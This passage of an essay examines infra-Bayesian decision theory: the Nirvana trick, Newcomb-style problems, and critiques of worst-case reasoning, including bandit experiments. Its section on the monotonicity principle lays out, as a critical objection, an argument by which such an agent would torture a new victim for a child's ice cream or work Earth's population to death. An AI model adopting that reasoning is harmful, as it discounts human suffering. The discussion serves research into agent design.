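A finite Nirvana would need a large value, N, to make Murphy prefer the true prediction. If Murphy falsely predicts both/both for an agent with the policy both/one, the agent expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N. Murphy prefers the true prediction only if this exceeds 99.01, so N must be more than $9,802. If Omega erred once in a million times, N would have to be about $99 million. With a smaller Nirvana, the agent might still choose the right policy, but it would greatly underestimate what that policy earns.

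Kosoy and Appel found two ways to deal with a predictor that never errs. One is to give the situations that never arise an infinitesimal probability, so that Murphy still has to avoid false predictions about them, but this makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other is for the agent to add noise itself, using a biased coin that occasionally reverses its intended action. Omega has to predict the intention before the toss, and then fills the box according to the action it expects after the toss. Suppose the agent intends to take only B when it sees a full box, and Murphy predicts that it intends to take both. When the coin reverses the action, Omega expects the agent to take only B and fills the box. The agent then sees a full box, and its intention contradicts the prediction. Learning agents often need some random exploration anyway, but Kosoy called both solutions "a little hacky"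 on AXRP and said she saw no deep justification for adding the coin.

### Paying in counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays expects 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950, and one that refuses expects $0. Murphy could deny a paying agent the $1 million by predicting a refusal, but the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent would then pay and reach Nirvana. He therefore has to predict correctly, and paying is the better policy. The agent pays even after it has seen heads, when paying can only lose it $100, because its update keeps the $500,000 from the tails branch in the calculation. A causal decision theorist would refuse at that point, and so would an evidential one, who judges an action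 by what it indicates about the world, even though the latter takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

Paying is also the right choice under updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that was best before it observed anything. Appel and Kosoy proved that their most general hypotheses reproduce UDT's choice in any single problem where the environment depends on the policy, as long as very late changes of policy have little effect now. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

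### Is the answer built in?

One commenter objected in 2023 that the Nirvana trick produces only the result its designers built in. The designers assign infinite reward to the cases they want to exclude, so the minimum excludes them, but they could have removed those cases directly. The commenter thought the failure in transparent Newcomb supported this objection, because the trick enforces consistency only where someone has arranged for an inconsistency to show up.

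Kosoy replied that the later formalism doesn't need a Nirvana state. It represents an impossible event by letting the set of distributions that follows an action be empty. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity. If utilities range from 0 to 1, the corresponding value is 1, which explains why there were two versions of Nirvana. Appel later found that the empty sets also appear without anyone adding them. Suppose a hypothesis describes whole histories of the world, including what the agent does. To find what follows from an action, the agent keeps only the histories in which it takes that action. If the agent does something else in every history, none are left.

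This is close to the commenter's proposal to cross the cases out, and it answers the complaint that the infinite reward is arbitrary. But the agent's hypothesis still has to include the fact that Omega predicts correctly, and once it does, choosing one box takes very little further reasoning.

But Kosoy considered the Nirvana state a detail. Her main reply was that the real test is whether an agent can learn to do well when it plays such games repeatedly. Causal and evidential decision theory assume an agent that already knows how the world works. A classical reinforcement learner starts without that knowledge. It learns to take one box in repeated Newcomb, but it can fail to reach the best reward in other repeated games with a predictor. Aryal and colleagues cite a similar result that James Bell and others proved in 2021. In such games, learners that estimate the value of each action can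 converge only to policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them, which may not include the optimal one.

An infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, provably converges to the payoff that UDT would earn, if the game is pseudocausal and the agent's prior includes the right law. An agent that tried whole policies one after another would also reach that payoff eventually, but Kosoy wants one that learns much faster by exploiting regularities in the game. She acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet found an algorithm with a good regret bound for the hypotheses that counterfactual mugging requires, in which part of the world's state is hidden from the agent.

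The learning argument seems to me the stronger of her two replies, but there is little experimental evidence for it so far.

 The May 2026 implementation by Aryal and colleagues includes a run of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and $10 in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads that probability and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

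10 · [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box and α the predictor's accuracy. Raising p increases the expected reward if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, if α is above 0.55. The optimal policy is therefore to always take one box when α is above 0.55 and to always take both when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives an expected reward of 5.5. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy throughout.

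But the programmers gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they made the prediction depend directly on the agent's policy. Each policy had a single expected reward, so Murphy had nothing to choose. The agent maximized ordinary expected value over policies and didn't need the Nirvana trick. The paper acknowledges that the agent also had nothing to learn. The run confirms that the software can represent a predictor, but it doesn't test Kosoy's claim about learning.

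### Should an agent plan for the impossible?

Kosoy also came to doubt that an agent ought to succeed in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Under UDT, the agent should stick to its policy even after it sees something its hypothesis ruled out. A learning agent should instead drop that hypothesis and rely on its others. For example, if a hypothesis implies that the box will be empty and the agent finds it full, the agent can no longer use that hypothesis to decide what to do.

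This bears on an older debate about which decision problems are fair. Anyone can invent a problem that rewards every agent except one kind, so a failure counts against a decision theory only if the problem is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these problems, pointed out that some problems would reward an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. He proposed that in a fair problem, the outcome can depend on what the agent chooses but not on how it arrives at the choice. Newcomb's problem and its transparent version both meet this condition. Kosoy would also require pseudocausality, because without it she doesn't think agents can learn to do well. The commenter expected more of learning agents, and she answered that there is probably an impossibility theorem, though nobody in the exchange produced one.

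She then corrected herself, saying that the agent would take one box in a repeated version of transparent Newcomb under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it. The agent can still depart from UDT in other problems. Suppose it presses one of two buttons before playing, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent may take both boxes, because it doesn't regard a version that pressed the unintended button as really itself, and so treats that version as unpredictable.

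Daniel Filan raised a different worry after interviewing Kosoy. Since the theory handles only pseudocausal problems, he suspected that it deals with an environment's statistics and not its internal workings. He expected that progress on transparent Newcomb would need a better account of uncertainty about logical facts, such as what a given program will output. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the structure of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis reflects the structure of the game. The amount of experience an agent needs should therefore depend on the game's complexity, which wouldn't be true if the agent treated the game as a black box.

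Filan accepted that "statistics" might be the wrong word, but he still thought that the theory selects actions that do well across a distribution, when it should be based on what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy granted that this was partly true, since an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn and can't be a system of logical relationships given to it in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn from repeated play that Omega's predictions never fail, which is enough for it to take only one box. It doesn't need to know that Omega succeeds by running a copy of the agent's program, which is the kind of fact Filan wanted a decision theory to use.

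## Objections to assuming the worst

Worst-case reasoning had critics before infra-Bayesianism existed. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares (2014) criticized the rule of maximizing minimum expected utility, which is the maximin rule applied to a single credal set. He had been arguing with a friend who followed the rule and believed that a certain coin's chance of landing heads was between 40% and 60%. The friend would not pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1.10 on heads, or for the matching ticket on tails, but he would buy both together for $1.00 because that guaranteed a gain of 10 cents.

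Soares, an AI safety researcher, described a Bayesian agent called Paranoid Perry that makes the same choices as someone following the worst-case rule. Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after seeing the bet, and always picks the worst one for Perry. For a ticket on heads, that is 40% heads, which makes the ticket worth only 44 cents, so Perry refuses it. Soares thought this literal belief in Murphy was unreasonable unless there really is an adversary, and concluded that a rule that makes people act like Perry is unreasonable too.

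### Does the rule make an agent cautious?

Soares devised a game in which assuming the worst isn't careful, though people often like the rule because it sounds careful. A player faces one of two boxes, has Knightian uncertainty about which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expected gain $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expected gain $5) | gain $10 |
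| Worst expected gain | $3 | $2 |

Perry opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. A Bayesian opens drawer B unless they think box 1 is more than five times as likely as box 2. Perry guards only against uncertainty about the box and freely takes all other risks.

Soares would put caution into the utility function rather than assume the worst. He would take a sure $100 over a gamble with a 99.9% chance of winning $101 and a 0.1% chance of losing $898. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but the small chance of losing $898 matters more to him than the likely extra dollar. He is right that maximin is a poor substitute for risk aversion. But Kosoy and Appel adopted it to address a different problem, that an agent can't describe the whole world. An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a risk-averse utility function.

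Another of his examples is harder to dismiss. Two tennis players have finished a match, and Perry has Knightian uncertainty about whether the probability that Anabel won is 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers a billion to one on whichever player Perry chooses. Perry refuses, because whichever player it backs, the worst case is that the other one won. Perry could solve this by tossing a coin that Murphy can't predict to choose the player. Its expected gain would then be almost half a billion times the stake, whoever won. Without such a coin, the maximin rule does lead Perry to refuse the bet.

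Soares also complained that Perry plays defensively forever, however favorable the environment turns out to be. An infra-Bayesian agent can at least learn that its environment is favorable in some regular way, but it keeps assuming the worst about whatever a law leaves open. Soares considered any division of uncertainty into two kinds arbitrary. Kosoy's division is less arbitrary than Perry's, since the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, but a programmer who writes the hypotheses by hand still has to decide what they leave open.

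### Why not assume the best?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarized the theory for a newsletter and asked why an agent has to reason from the worst case. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match.

For Newcomb's problem, it does. Replace Murphy with a friendly chooser, and replace the infinite reward for exposing a false prediction with an infinite penalty. Taking only box B then earns 100 if Omega predicted it and minus infinity otherwise, so the best case is 100. The best case for taking both boxes is 1. The friendly chooser avoids false predictions for the same reason Murphy did, and the agent takes one box. Kosoy agreed that this mirrored trick works. (Both halves have to change. As Appel pointed out, an infinite penalty combined with worst-case reasoning makes every policy equally hopeless.)

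She answered that only the worst case yields a guarantee. If the true environment obeys a law the agent can learn, a maximin agent will eventually earn at least what that law guarantees. Ellsberg's urn shows why an optimist has no such guarantee. The optimist assumes there are 60 black balls when betting on black, and so values that bet at 4 units of utility, against 2 for the bet on red. But 4 is only an upper bound, and if all 60 balls are yellow, the bet on black is worth nothing.

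Kosoy also reported an unpublished theorem about a series of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum that a policy must earn in each environment. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions, finding a policy that meets the strictest achievable requirement is equivalent to solving some infra-Bayesian problem. If this is right, anyone who wants guarantees of almost any kind is already doing worst-case reasoning in some form.

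Shah also questioned whether worst-case reasoning resembles sensible risk aversion. Suppose another agent produces some of the bits in a sequence, and you suspect that it slightly favours 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet on 1. For an infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set gives 1 a probability of at least p, with p the lowest value in the set, a bet of x dollars at even odds has a worst-case value of x(2p − 1). This is proportional to x, so the agent bets either everything it can or nothing.

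Kosoy replied that general infradistributions can recommend intermediate bets. Appel added that an agent with several hypotheses would probably bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. Shah then asked which facts about the world would determine the right infradistribution, rather than one chosen afterwards to fit the behaviour. A credal set at least has a plain meaning, that the true distribution lies inside it. Kosoy answered that a general infradistribution sets a floor on expected utility that varies with the true distribution. This explains what a general infradistribution means but gives the agent's designer little help in choosing one.

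### Mixing the best case with the worst

A less extreme rule comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, it scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With a credal set Θ and a weight t on the worst case, the score of an action a is

H(a) = t · min over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(a)] + (1 − t) · max over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(a)].

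Setting t = 1 gives maximin, and t = 0 gives pure optimism. Kosoy showed that an agent following Hurwicz's rule chooses as a maximin agent with a different credal set would. Let a* be an action with the highest score, and let μ* be the distribution in Θ under which a* does best. The new set, Θ_t, consists of all the mixtures tμ + (1 − t)μ*, with μ in Θ. The proof is short:

1. The worst case of any action a over Θ_t is t times its worst case over Θ, plus (1 − t) times its expected utility under μ*.
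2. Its expected utility under μ* is at most its best case over Θ, so its worst case over Θ_t is at most H(a).
3. For a*, the two are equal, because μ* is the best case for a*.
4. Suppose a maximin agent with the set Θ_t chooses b. Its worst case there is at least that of a*, which is H(a*). By step 2, H(b) is at least as high, so b is also a best choice under Hurwicz's rule.

The urn example shows how much this reduction achieves. With t = 0.4, the bet on black scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which beats 2 for red. Here μ* is the urn with 60 black balls, and Θ_t contains the distributions that give black a probability between 0.4 and 0.67. In the choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the first bet wins by 4.4 to 4. For that bet, μ* is the urn with 60 yellow balls and Θ_t gives black a probability between 0 and 0.27, so the two sets don't overlap.

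So the new set depends on the utility function and the available options, and building it requires already knowing what Hurwicz's rule recommends. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses one policy for its whole life, so it would need to change the set only once. Kosoy argued that if the utility function is simple and t is not too small, a prior that favours simple hypotheses still does so after the change. With a complicated utility function, the new prior is biased. The guarantee may also fail, because Θ_t is smaller than Θ and may leave out the truth. If the urn has no black balls, the bet on black earns 0, although its worst case over Θ_t is 2.4.

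Minimax regret, another popular alternative, picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the environment it is in. Kosoy noted that this too reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. With utilities between 0 and 1, one way to do the reduction is to give each environment a bonus of 1 minus the highest utility any policy could achieve there. A policy's utility plus the bonus then equals 1 minus its regret, so maximizing the worst-case sum minimizes the worst-case regret. The bonus is an offset like the b in an infradistribution, and computing it requires the utility function.

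Maximin violates dominance, the principle that an option which is never worse than another and sometimes better should be strictly preferred. If two policies have the same worst case, maximin is indifferent between them, even if one does better everywhere else. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) points out that Hurwicz's rule violates dominance too.

Kosoy has looked for a deeper reason to favour maximin by asking which decision rules let an agent learn some natural class of laws. Maximin passes this test, and so does the Hurwicz rule, which uses a fixed mixture of the worst and best cases. Rules that never rate a larger set of possibilities lower, such as pure optimism, also seem to pass, but she finds them uninteresting because they in effect treat nature as a collaborator. A rule that adds the worst cases for two different reward functions fails in general. Whether any other rules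 pass is an open question. If none do, that would be a new kind of argument for maximin, but it wouldn't exclude the Hurwicz rule.

### What caution costs in practice

Murphy had nothing to choose in the Newcomb run by Aryal and colleagues, but their implementation also includes two bandit experiments in which he has a choice. In one, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.4.

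The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the permitted range. The first arm is better at only one corner, where it pays with probability 0.7 and the second pays with probability 0.4. Pulling the first arm can lose up to 0.5 per round compared with the better choice, while pulling the second can lose at most 0.3. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pull the second arm, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, which few Bayesians would deny.

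The agent keeps choosing the second arm even if the first pays better for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then cut its payments once the agent switched. The same behavior is what Soares disliked about Perry. An agent that gave some prior weight to a law with fixed payment rates could have learned to switch, but this agent's prior included no such law.

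In the other, higher-stakes experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has no other risks, but in a risky world the better arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is safe or risky, and uses ordinary probabilities for the rest. The greedy Bayesian agents always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

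| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. It does much worse in mostly safe worlds, where each pull of the wrong arm adds 0.4 to its regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means 99 wrong pulls. The agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that is the arm that could be a trap.

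The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage depends on comparing it with a Bayesian that was 99% sure of safety in worlds that were nearly all dangerous. The reported regrets fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world, which makes that arm worse than the other by 9.6 on average. In a safe world, it is better by 0.4. Pulling it is therefore a good bet only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%, so a Bayesian who gave risky worlds even a 10% chance would have avoided the trap.

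The programmers also chose to treat the uncertainty about safe and risky worlds as Knightian. Under the theory, they could equally have treated the two as separate laws with prior probabilities, as in the example of the gambler and the meteor. The agent would then have weighed the danger much as a Bayesian does.

An agent that loses 1,000 on the trapped arm can stop pulling it, so the arm is also milder than the irreversible traps that Matolcsi discusses in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

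Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret still grows linearly, so its average loss per round doesn't shrink. They measure regret against someone who knows the true world, whereas the √T bounds for robust bandits measure it against someone who knows only the law. By that standard, the agent that always pulls the second arm in the first experiment has no regret.

### One more victim

The most disturbing objection is about what an agent might do if it assumes the worst about places it can't see. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent acts as if no event had negative value, a result called the monotonicity principle. Matolcsi argued in 2023 that the principle also follows from ordinary infra-Bayesianism, given a moral assumption that many people would accept.

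Suppose the agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and a child will get an ice cream as a result. The argument that it should accept runs as follows:

1. The agent knows nothing about some regions of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, so its hypotheses allow them to contain anything.
2. Murphy fills these regions with the worst things possible. They include vast numbers of exact copies of this very person, suffering in exactly this way.
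3. Each additional copy of the same suffering adds less badness than the one before.
4. One more victim therefore adds almost nothing to the total. Murphy hasn't hidden any copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good, so the ice cream counts in full.

For example, if the badness of harming n identical victims is √n, the first victim adds 1, but one more on top of a trillion adds only 0.0000005. If badness adds up linearly, the extra victim still adds 1 and the argument fails.

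Matolcsi supported the third premise by arguing that a simulation of torture does not seem to become twice as bad if the computer performs every step twice to check for errors, or if it has wider wires. Kosoy's physicalism makes the stronger assumption that an identical experience happening twice is no different from it happening once. A Bayesian can hold the same moral view without trouble. In a huge universe there may be many copies of the torture, but without Murphy there is no reason to expect fewer copies of the ice cream.

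Kosoy rejected the first premise as a claim about infra-Bayesianism in general. Physicalism assumes Knightian uncertainty under which anything might be running as a simulation somewhere. She adopted this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well mathematically when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

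Her reply seems correct. Suppose an agent gives 95% probability to a law under which nobody is suffering inside quarks, and 5% to a law under which anything might be there. The agent then gives the harm to a new victim at least 95% of its full weight, which outweighs the pleasure of any ice cream. But the agent can't look inside a quark to confirm the first law, so its good behaviour depends on the prior it started with.

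For physicalism itself, the problem remains, and Kosoy has called it the strongest objection to that theory. She has suggested that the agent might still create little suffering, because in a finite universe the same resources could produce happiness instead. Matolcsi wasn't reassured, because such an agent would be willing to work the population of Earth to death to launch its space probes slightly sooner. Once it had produced all the ordinary pleasures, it might also produce rarer ones, such as the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, and it would give the torture no weight.

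### Worlds that are already worse than chaos

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Matolcsi's argument, thought pessimism was usually justified because random changes nearly always damage highly ordered things such as bodies and cities, and an agent that is uncertain about its world is in effect making partly random changes. But random changes can improve a situation that is worse than chaos. A student who has learned the wrong answers to a five-option test may score nothing, but would score about 20% by guessing at random. Similarly, a shower of meteorites could make a minefield safer by setting off the mines. If a hostile intelligence had arranged the world to maximize suffering, random disruption would probably help, but Murphy would make the agent expect it to do harm.

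A multiple-choice test is a weak example against maximin, because the rule recommends guessing at random. If Murphy chooses the answer key to a test with five options per question, any fixed set of answers scores 0 in the worst case, while guessing with a die he can't predict scores 20% on average. The objection is stronger when the agent knows how bad its situation is but has no idea what intervening would do. Murphy can then make the result of intervening even worse, so the agent leaves the situation alone unless it has learned a law about the effects of intervening.

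Dearnaley proposed setting the utility of complete disorder at zero and having Murphy push outcomes towards zero from either side. Murphy would then work against anyone trying to build a hell. Dearnaley said he didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs. The agent would at least lose its guarantee, since an outcome below zero could be worse than the agent had calculated.

### Has the theory explained anything else?

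Matolcsi studied the theory for more than three months before writing a critical review in 2023. His broader complaint was that the theory had produced few results beyond itself. He had expected the imposing mathematics to contain answers, but found mostly definitions and conjectures, and very few properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent. He advised newcomers to try the underlying problems themselves before reading the theory.

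He compared infra-Bayesianism with complex analysis, which has beautiful theorems about its own objects but is respected because it solved problems people already cared about, such as the distribution of prime numbers. By that standard, he credited infra-Bayesianism with Newcomb's problem and little else. He thought outsiders overestimated it, and mentioned a group of young researchers who had asked him whether it could already merge competing scientific theories into one model.

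Kosoy answered that what counts as an outside result depends on the problem one started with. Her problem was to find a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and regret bounds are part of such a theory. Regret bounds for bandits are toy results, but they may be necessary steps towards stronger ones, and she could imagine a bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would be close to general intelligence. She was comfortable with a research programme producing only internal results for a long time.

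The regret bounds of 2025 and 2026 are progress by her standard. The trap bandit comes closer to meeting Matolcsi's standard, because it compares an infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian on a task that either could face. But a Bayesian with a sensible prior did just as well on that task.
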